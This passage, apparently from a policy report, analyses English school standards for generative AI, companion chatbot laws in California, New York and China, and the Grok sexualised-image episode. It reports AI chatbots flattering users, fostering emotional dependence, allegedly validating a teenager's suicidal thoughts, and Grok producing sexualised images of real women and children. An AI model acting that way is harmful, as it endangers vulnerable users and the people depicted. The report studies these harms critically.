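| Filtering; monitoring; emotional and social development; mental health | Those that learners use | 2, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Cognitive development | Those that learners use | 2, 4 and 6 |
| Security; privacy; intellectual property; design and testing; governance; manipulation | All | None |

The first two rows apply to a marking tool that sends feedback to pupils, but not to a tool that only drafts lesson plans for teachers. The marking tool is covered even though neither row lists use case 3, because the department describes its lists as "not limited to" the use cases named.

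A stated purpose makes testing easier. A supplier that sells a maths tutor for 12-year-olds can collect the questions that 12-year-olds ask about maths, whereas the maker of a general chatbot has no comparable set of questions. But the tutor's underlying model can still write love letters and give medical advice, and some pupils will ask it to. The stated purpose limits only what the supplier has promised, so the supplier has to add restrictions to limit what the product does.

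### Filters, alerts and tests

The filtering standard covers what pupils can generate as well as what they can find. A filter should work throughout a conversation and across languages, images and common misspellings, and should take account of context and the pupil's age. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) allowed suppliers to meet this standard with a separate filter on top of the product. Under the 2026 version, the filter should be part of the product, so that a school buys a complete solution.

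Under the monitoring standard, the product records prompts and responses. If a pupil looks for prohibited content, the product blocks it, explains why in age-appropriate language and alerts a supervisor at the school. It also reports anything that suggests a child may be at risk. Since 2026, the product should not work until the school has entered and confirmed the contact details of its designated safeguarding lead, the staff member responsible for child protection.

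The security standard includes "robust protection" against jailbreaking and against users who try to reprogram the product. Suppliers should also test each new version or model before release, with a realistic range of users and uses. For products aimed at children, the testers should include children.

None of these standards sets a numerical threshold. If a supplier sends its tutor 300 varied requests for a finished essay and the tutor never writes one, the supplier can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar requests is below 1 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Pupils making 50,000 such requests in a term could still receive up to 500 finished essays. The department expects "sufficient" testing but leaves the supplier to decide whether 300 requests are enough.

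### The four additions of 2026

The 2025 version described outcomes and left the method to suppliers. The new sections are much more specific about how a product should behave.

The section on cognitive development covers cognitive offloading, the department's term for pupils letting the product think for them. By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should ask for the pupil's first step or current understanding, offer a hint, and add detail gradually. It should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should also detect offloading, such as when a pupil pastes text into an answer box or accepts a suggestion that fills in most of an answer. Teachers should receive reports of how often pupils ask the product to do the work for them and how often it does.

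Under the standard on emotional and social development, products should not suggest that they are people. The department prefers "this system generates suggestions" to "I think", and rules out names and avatars that make a product seem like a person. It makes an exception for short role play with a teaching purpose, such as ordering a meal from a French waiter. Products should not invite pupils to talk about personal matters or tell them that nobody else will understand. They should also have time limits, including a hard limit that only a teacher or administrator can reset. Emotional dependence on chatbots has mostly been a concern outside school, but the department applies the same concern to homework tools.

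Under the mental health standard, products should look for signs of distress. These include mentions of self-harm, a sudden increase in requests for help, more use at night and phrases such as "no one will help". Products should then direct the pupil to human support, such as a teacher, a relative or a crisis service, and can alert the safeguarding lead.

The manipulation section also covers tools for teachers. It rules out flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt, peer pressure, and designs that prolong use or steer people towards paid options.

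These sections give "safety" a meaning found in none of the Chinese, European or Korean rules. In a classroom in England, a polite, accurate and clearly labelled AI-generated essay on *Macbeth* can be a safety failure because the pupil didn't write it, even though it contains none of China's 31 risks.

### A pupil asks for a finished essay

The supplier of a hypothetical AI English tutor for 14-year-olds has registered it as a digital assistant and a writing aid. A pupil types, "Write my essay on whether Macbeth is to blame for his own downfall."

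The tutor records a request for offloading. Instead of writing the essay, it asks which character the pupil thinks has the most influence on Macbeth. When the pupil answers "his wife", the tutor suggests looking again at the scene before the murder to find one line that supports this, and doesn't call the answer brilliant.

The pupil then pastes in three paragraphs from a website. The tutor treats this as more offloading and asks for the argument in the pupil's own words. After the pupil has written a clumsy but original paragraph, the tutor can show a fuller model answer. If the pupil tries to switch to the writing aid to get the essay faster, the product should make the switch harder or require a teacher's approval.

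If the pupil writes "I can't do this and no one will help", the AI tutor directs them to a teacher or another trusted adult and may alert the safeguarding lead. It ends the session at the time limit. The teacher can later see how long the pupil worked and how often they asked for finished text.

Two parts of this depend on the supplier's judgement. The department doesn't define a genuine attempt, so a pupil may learn that one careless sentence is enough to unlock the answer. And if the supplier had registered the product only as a research and writing aid, it could have argued that the cognitive standards barely apply, because their list of use cases omits such aids and the department describes them as places "where full solutions may be more readily available". The words "not limited to" count against this reading, but the omission is odd because a writing aid is the product a pupil is most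 likely to ask for an essay.

### Experiments on learning with AI

The cognitive development section cites no studies, though the department carried out literature reviews and expert interviews before both versions, according to slides in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026). *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the section's rule on hints, conducted in a Turkish secondary school. The experiment randomly assigned whole classes to practise maths with only books and notes, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Nearly a thousand pupils took part over four sessions, each ending with an exam taken without AI.

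During practice, pupils using the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those using books, and pupils using the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users did 17 per cent worse than the book group, while the tutor's users did about as well as the book group. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without producing any lasting gain. They may not be the only reason, because the tutor's instructions, unlike the ordinary chatbot's, also contained the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem.

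A British trial by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), was more encouraging. It tested a tutoring model with 165 pupils in five secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before a pupil saw it, and approved about three quarters with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2 per cent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had human tutors alone. With so few pupils, the difference could be due to chance, and both organisations have an interest in the result. The trial also relied on a person checking each message, which a product that meets the standards wouldn't have.

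The evidence on essays is thinner and comes from adults. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Most of the ChatGPT group then had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, which was rare in the other two groups. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers a task using an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one.

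Together, these studies give reasonable support to the rule against giving full answers by default. They provide little evidence about harm to children's development over years, which is the department's stated concern, because the tests came within minutes or weeks. None tested time limits or the ban on "I think".

The government relied on individual cases for the mental health section. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, Bridget Phillipson referred to "high profile cases" that had raised the possibility of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

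### What pupils asked for

The department also drew on a consultation of more than 1,000 pupils, aged roughly 10 to 18, in 23 schools and other settings between 1 November and 15 December 2025. In *Generative AI in Education*, Davies describes workshops of one or two hours in which pupils discussed AI tools and voted on statements, ten of which the organisers had written with the department. Pupils proposed a "school mode", step-by-step help instead of direct answers, and daily time limits. A clear majority of groups agreed that AI tutors should never talk with pupils about personal issues such as friendships.

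Several of the new standards closely match these wishes. The match gives the standards some legitimacy, but a vote isn't evidence that a time limit protects anyone's mental health. Some of the youngest pupils also said that "AI can't get mad at you", which they saw as an advantage.

The standards gave pupils less than they wanted on two points. Almost all groups wanted an official check that tools were safe, accurate and unbiased before schools used them, even if it delayed the latest models. Pupils also worried about false information, but none of the standards' headings covers accuracy. The nearest provisions are the ban on unjustified confidence and the expectation that a product performs as intended. A product could arguably meet both and still be inaccurate, for example if an AI history tutor gave a wrong date without sounding certain.

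### Answering for another company's model

Most edtech companies license a large model rather than train their own, and add instructions, filters and a user interface. The department accepts that some standards "need to be met further up the supply chain", but it makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for ensuring they are met.

Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, expected many tools then in use or under consideration to fall short of the standards. Davies argues that the underlying models tend towards flattery and fast answers, so suppliers have to counteract those tendencies. A supplier can instruct the model to give hints and avoid "I think", and use a second program to catch lapses in its output. But it can't inspect the training data, and it has to rely on a contract because it can't independently confirm that the model's maker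 isn't keeping pupils' essays for training. If the maker updates the model, earlier test results may no longer hold.

A good argument for the department's choice is that a school has one supplier to complain to, and that supplier knows the users are children, while the model's maker may not. But a small supplier has little bargaining power over a large AI company, and the English standards do not require that company to help. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires model providers to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do.

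### Watching pupils and protecting their privacy

The product has to detect personal disclosures, log conversations, measure each pupil's emotional engagement and report worrying patterns. It also has to store as little personal data as possible and restrict access to it. The department compromises by giving teachers figures on the nature of a pupil's engagement without showing them what the pupil wrote. But the safeguarding lead would often need to see what the pupil wrote to decide what to do, so someone has to keep it.

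False alarms make this harder. If 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious distress in a given week, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will send the safeguarding lead 9 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Each false alert may prompt an adult to read a child's private messages for no good reason, and a lead who gets 20 false alerts a week may begin to skim them. The department lists references to anxiety and use at night among the signs of distress, but a pupil revising late for a psychology exam would also show both.

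### Harmful or inappropriate

The filtering standard depends on the phrase "harmful or inappropriate content", which the department doesn't define. The Online Safety Act partly clarifies "harmful" by naming pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The meaning of "inappropriate" is less settled and varies with age. A 16-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet* has to discuss suicide, and a history class has to discuss genocide.

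The department expects filters to take account of context, but it sets no limit on how many questions they may wrongly block, so a supplier worried about complaints has an incentive to block too much. Under China's standard, a model fails if it refuses more than 5 per cent of the questions it must answer.

The department has recognised that suppliers need examples. It invited people, through the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, to send in imagined products that meet the standards, fail them or fall in between. The deadline was 16 October 2026, nine months after suppliers were supposed to start applying the new sections.

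### From self-declaration to certification

For now, suppliers mostly assess their own products against the standards. Teachmate (2026), whose platform for teachers has over 380,000 users, published a table explaining how it meets each one. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop the standards. Schools have no independent result to compare with the table, though it may well be accurate. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten edtech platforms, told Parliament that documents are not enough and called for independent audits of how systems behave.

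The government at first resisted firmer rules. It rejected amendments to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have introduced edtech standards and promised only to "consider consulting" on certification for generative AI tools, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

The consultation on the certification scheme opened on 10 November 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the department would run the scheme itself and could require companies by law to take part if too few joined. The scheme would also cover products other than generative AI, such as pupil record systems and filters. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". The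 concerns behind the 2026 additions could therefore become conditions for a certificate.

A week later Paul Waugh, the minister responsible for AI in education, said schools should not use AI chatbots at all (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). The department's standards still list chatbots under use case 4.

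## Companion chatbots, emotional dependence and self-harm

Under England's school standards, suppliers should not make homework tools seem human, but the standards don't apply to the chatbots that teenagers use at home. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for continuing emotional or social interaction. Some, such as Replika, offer an invented friend, partner or mentor. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general chatbots that some people treat as friends. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a Minnesota report in which roughly half of teenagers said they used companion chatbots, 24 per cent at least weekly and 11 per cent daily.

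### How harm builds up in a long conversation

Suppose a lonely 15-year-old tells a chatbot about school every night. The chatbot responds with sympathy and says it is always there. When she complains about her mother, it agrees that her mother doesn't understand her. When she wonders whether to confide in a friend, it tells her there is no hurry. A kind person might say any of these things, and none of them breaks an ordinary content rule. But after three months the girl may have stopped confiding in anyone else.

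The technology makes this pattern more likely. A language model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so a month of gloomy talk can influence the next answer if the product has a memory. Developers also fine-tune models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and confirm what they already believe. The Assembly committee quotes researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London who describe an "echo chamber of one", a feedback loop in which the chatbot reinforces a vulnerable user's beliefs and the user's replies then push the chatbot further in the same direction.

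Testers who use a list of forbidden outputs miss emotional dependence because they check one answer at a time. The replies in the example could all pass China's question-bank test. To find the dependence, a tester would have to read or simulate weeks of conversation and then decide how much reliance on a chatbot is too much.

Long conversations also make outright failures more likely. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to a California Senate press release, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, which implies roughly 200 mentions by him. If a chatbot responds well to 99 per cent of such messages, the chance of at least one bad response to 200 of them is

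1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87 per cent. This assumes that failures are independent, which is probably too generous, since a conversation that has gone wrong once can keep going wrong. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows.

### What counts as a companion

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can't discuss unrelated topics or mental health, and simple voice assistants. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that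 the law may reach chatbots not designed purely for social use. The Assembly committee's staff go further and say that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots.

China's Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, adopted on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, apply according to the service a company offers. In City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, factual question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction. The regulator narrowed the definition from the December 2025 draft, which had neither the exclusions nor the word "continuing".

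New York acted before either of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's 2025 law has similar transparency and safety provisions to California's. Its definition covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

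### The duties in California and China

| | California's SB 243 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; always for known minors | Notice to all users, with pop-ups for those who show signs of dependence |
| Crises | Published protocol, and referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Calming replies and encouragement to seek help; if the user's life is clearly at risk, intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact |
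| Minors | Reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement | No virtual partners or relatives; guardian's consent below age 14 for other services; a minors' mode with parental controls |
| Time | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use |
| Reporting | Yearly report to the state's suicide prevention office from July 2027 | Safety assessment sent to the provincial regulator before launch and when the service reaches certain sizes |
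| Liability | Injured people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Lawyers disagree about which users China's two-hour reminder is for. In Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), it is only for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone.

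The largest difference is that China's measures address dependence itself. They prohibit providers from pandering to users so much that users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service. SB 243 has no such rule. The ban on excessive pandering is hard to apply, though, because it includes no test for when pandering becomes excessive, and a provider could argue that a lonely user had few relationships to damage.

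China also requires more checks than California does before a product reaches the public. The provider assesses its crisis procedures, training data and protection of minors, and must repeat the assessment when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial regulators review the reports every year, and app stores must check that a companion app's provider has completed the assessment. In California, operators will report their protocols and the number of times they referred someone to a crisis service. A rise in that number could result from more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector, and the number won't include people the detector missed.

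### A 15-year-old under both laws

The girl in the example uses a general-purpose chatbot for 50 minutes a night. After five months, or about 125 hours of conversation, she mentions that she has been hurting herself.

Under California's SB 243, the chatbot probably counts as a companion because it remembers her and can sustain a relationship, even if its maker sells it as a tool for work and study. The operator must refer her to a crisis service. If it knows she is a minor, it must also tell her that she is talking to AI. She never sees the law's break reminder, because none of her sessions lasts three hours. The law doesn't require the operator to tell her parents or anyone else.

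In China, the result depends on whether the regulator looks at how the company presents the product or at what this user does with it, which the measures don't settle. The provider can say it offers factual answers and help with work, both of which the measures exclude. But those exclusions apply only when a service involves no continuing emotional interaction, and she has had five months of it. In a Chinese law article, Dong and Wang (2026) also find that the measures' concepts need clearer definition, and they recommend combining a general definition with a list.

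If the measures apply, the provider should already have her age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact, and should have put her in minors' mode. It must respond to her distress and encourage her to seek help. If she clearly shows that her life or health is in danger, it must also contact the guardian. A single mention of self-harm may or may not meet that threshold. If the measures don't apply, China's general rules still treat an answer that endangers her health as a content violation, but they don't require the provider to contact her family.

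Under New York's definition, the same chatbot could fall outside the law if its designers had not made it ask unprompted questions about feelings.

### Adam's Law and its limits

California has since added stricter rules for children through SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. They must also assess the risks to children before launching a new chatbot.

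Several provisions deal with gradual harm. By default, the chatbot may not use earlier conversations in later ones, and only a parent can change that setting. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering the child excessively. Unless a parent changes the limits, a session can last up to one hour and total daily use can reach two hours. The girl's 50 minutes a night are within both limits, so her protection would depend on the rules about memory and behaviour.

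Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the weaker final text, when the threat is credible and imminent, the operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

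Legislators softened other parts of the bill too. The June draft required yearly independent audits, while the final law requires the first by 2029 and then one every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The draft also let families claim punitive damages, a provision the final law omits. Gizmodo cites a Politico report that late amendments narrowed the situations in which families can sue. Public prosecutors can still seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a fault that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. The largest fine under China's measures is about $30,000, though the authorities there can also shut the service down.

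Adam's Law may also leave a gap from January to July 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed. Unless the state interprets Adam's Law differently, neither law would require operators to give minors break reminders during those months.

### Evidence on dependence and crisis responses

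OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The Assembly committee cites another OpenAI estimate, of roughly 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT made people worse, because people who are already in distress may turn to it to talk.

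Doctors' reports have the same limitation. According to the committee's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, one psychiatrist in San Francisco had treated 15 patients with delusions or similar symptoms after long chatbot use, though experts did not call the chatbots the cause. Early psychosis might lead a person to talk to a chatbot for hours, and the chatbot might then make the illness worse, but a series of cases can't separate these effects.

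Experiments are better at showing cause, but so far they have measured milder outcomes. In a 2026 *Science* paper that the committee describes, Cheng and colleagues found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than answers from people online. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such chatbots more and wanted to use them again. These findings are good evidence that sycophancy can change people's attitudes in the short term and that companies have a commercial reason to keep it, but they are only indirect evidence about self-harm.

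A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI came closer to measuring dependence. In 2025 they randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as the other way round. The trial also included no children.

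Crisis responses are easier to test. In 2025, researchers at the American institute RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated the risk of answering each one. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated most dangerous, but their responses to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent. Those models are now well over a year old. The researchers also asked each question with no prior conversation, so the test couldn't detect failures that may appear after months of conversation.

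Because it would be unethical to assign suicidal teenagers to a more or less sycophantic chatbot, more useful evidence might come from comparing users before and after a company changes its product, for example by turning off memory for minors by default, as Adam's Law will require. Researchers would need company data to do this. The June draft of the law included a way for them to get audit data, but the final version does not.

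### Lawsuits and investigations

Families began suing before California's SB 243 took effect. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him advice on methods. OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is correct, ChatGPT repeatedly did what SB 243 mainly requires in a crisis, and this did not prevent his death. The family's complaint is largely about ChatGPT's other responses to him.

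An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it. A judge rejected that defence in May 2025 and let the case go ahead on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Character.AI has since barred users under 18.

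In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, limit minors' use of them and make money from users' engagement. The FTC is gathering information through this inquiry and has not accused the companies in it of breaking the law.

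On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of claiming ChatGPT is safe while it acts as a "fake friend" to children. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

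OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards.

These suits largely avoid having to define a companion chatbot. A state that accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers has to prove what the company told them and why it was misleading, whether or not ChatGPT counts as a companion. A family that sues over a defective product has to prove that the defect contributed to a death, which is harder. Courts act only after the harm, so lawsuits can't replace checks before launch.

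### Benefits, privacy and free speech

Many users value these conversations. Fraser and colleagues, whom the Assembly committee quotes, report that people get comfort and emotional support from a chatbot that is always available and doesn't judge them. Some use one during illness or bereavement, or when they have little access to human help. Users often know that it isn't a person. Fraser and colleagues also warn that an undemanding companion could displace human relationships, especially for young people who are still learning how to have them.

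Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 for a similar reason. It would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other specified behaviour, and he feared that it might amount to a complete ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since no company can guarantee that a language model will never encourage such behaviour. OpenAI supported Adam's Law partly because it preserves teenagers' access to educational features and some uses of memory.

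As in schools, a company has to monitor private conversations to detect a crisis. China requires users of companion services to register and supply personal details. California relies mainly on an age range that a parent sets on the child's device, which reveals less. But once operators have notified a parent or learned of a serious case, Adam's Law also requires them to keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm.

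Notifying abusive parents can endanger a child. The California law therefore makes an exception when notification would risk serious harm, though the operator may have only the chat from which to judge that risk. China's measures direct providers to respect privacy but contain no similar exception to the duty to contact a guardian. Some teenagers who know their parents might get an alert will stop mentioning self-harm or switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

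In the United States, how much of this regulation stands could depend on free speech law. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, expects legal challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom the Assembly committee quotes, argues that AI has no speech rights of its own, but that restricting its output might violate people's rights. A company could claim that a chatbot's output expresses the company's editorial choices, and users could claim a right to receive the chatbot's answers.

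The committee's staff replied that most of the prohibited content would probably be illegal if an adult said it to a child. That is a strong argument for banning encouragement of self-harm, but a much weaker one for the final law's provisions against excessive flattery and encouraging emotional reliance, since an adult may legally do both. A court could uphold the self-harm ban and strike down those provisions, and the law's severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force.

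## Sexual images from Grok and the reach of online safety law

California's and China's companion rules protect chatbot users. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, raised a different problem in the winter of 2025–26, because people used it to make sexualised pictures of others. Grok has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns, and anyone on X can prompt it in a public thread. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, users asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real women and children, and the account posted the results publicly.

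Software for making fake sexual images already existed, but using it took several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how people used to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the fake in private and then publish it elsewhere. On X, one public request to Grok replaced these steps, often using a photo already on the site.

Requests to Grok for images surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had generated of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

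On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. About a week later it stopped everyone from using the Grok account to put real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X promised to block such images in countries where they are illegal. Grok then ignored most requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

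By then, France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil had begun investigating, according to TechSpot. The European Commission opened a formal case against X in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

### How researchers counted the images

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41 per cent, were sexualised pictures of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand.

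The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, got a higher figure. It judged 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000, or 65 per cent, to be sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. At that rate, about three million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days would be sexualised. The centre counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains much of the difference.

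Because the sample is so large, the sampling error on the 65 per cent figure is less than one percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That interval does not account for mistakes in judging age.

A third count supports the first. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of some 20,000 images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two figures suggests that about 43 per cent of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent.

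All three counts classified finished pictures, so they can't show how many depicted a real person who had not agreed. Fontana and colleagues came closer by also reading the conversations. They collected two million public exchanges with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X's restrictions, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualised depictions of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. Excluding 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture leaves 1,469, or 2.9 per cent of the exchanges analysed.

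The 65 per cent and 3 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the later study counted conversations instead of images and used a much stricter test. It also lost 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared, possibly because X had removed them. Still, it shows that Grok was making such images weeks after X said it had stopped them.

### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can interact only with the bot, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography.

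X is a service where users share content, so Ofcom could investigate it. But CREATe, a university research centre, explains that in early February Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok application. The Act's pornography rules would not have filled this gap, because the age checks they require are meant to keep children from seeing pornography and do not protect the women depicted in it.

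Even the case against X is open to legal doubt. In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls counts as regulated content. On X, the user typed the request, but Grok's account posted the picture, and the same company owns both services. The doubt disappears once another user reposts the picture, because Ofcom treats AI images that users share like any other user content.

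English criminal law has moved away from the position that a picture does little harm if nobody shares it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2025 law dealt with creating intimate images without consent, whether or not the creator shares them. One could still defend the Act because it applies as soon as someone shares a picture, but under the 2025 law's approach it makes little sense to regulate the service that spreads a picture and leave out the one that makes it.

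### The EU's ninth prohibited practice

The EU responded by banning a type of AI system. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no such ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states added one to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent at the same time. The ban became the ninth entry on the Act's list of prohibited practices and took effect on 2 December 2026.

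The ban covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky sets out the conditions. A provider breaks the ban if such material is the system's intended purpose, which covers apps sold for undressing people in photos. For any other system, all of the following must be true:

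- such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works
- users can get it without significant technical modification
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act doesn't treat people who use AI for private purposes as deployers, so most people who request such material are subject to national criminal law instead.

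Negotiators included the safeguards condition to spare general-purpose models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The result is closer to a product safety rule than an outright ban, since a company can sell a system that can make such images if the system has adequate safeguards against them. The fines are the highest in the Act, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

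The ban may not cover much of what Grok produced. A picture of a woman in a bikini arguably shows neither intimate parts nor explicit activity, and the ban exempts alterations that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts. In the Delft University study by Fontana and colleagues, the most common request, made in 60 per cent of cases, was for more revealing clothing. Requests to remove clothing or show more of the body appeared in 42 per cent of cases, and some of those would not have resulted in nudity either.

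The Commission could settle some of this in guidelines, but they weren't ready when the ban took effect, leaving providers to guess what counts as an adequate safeguard. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on a draft runs until 8 January 2027.

### Britain's new power and Australia's standard

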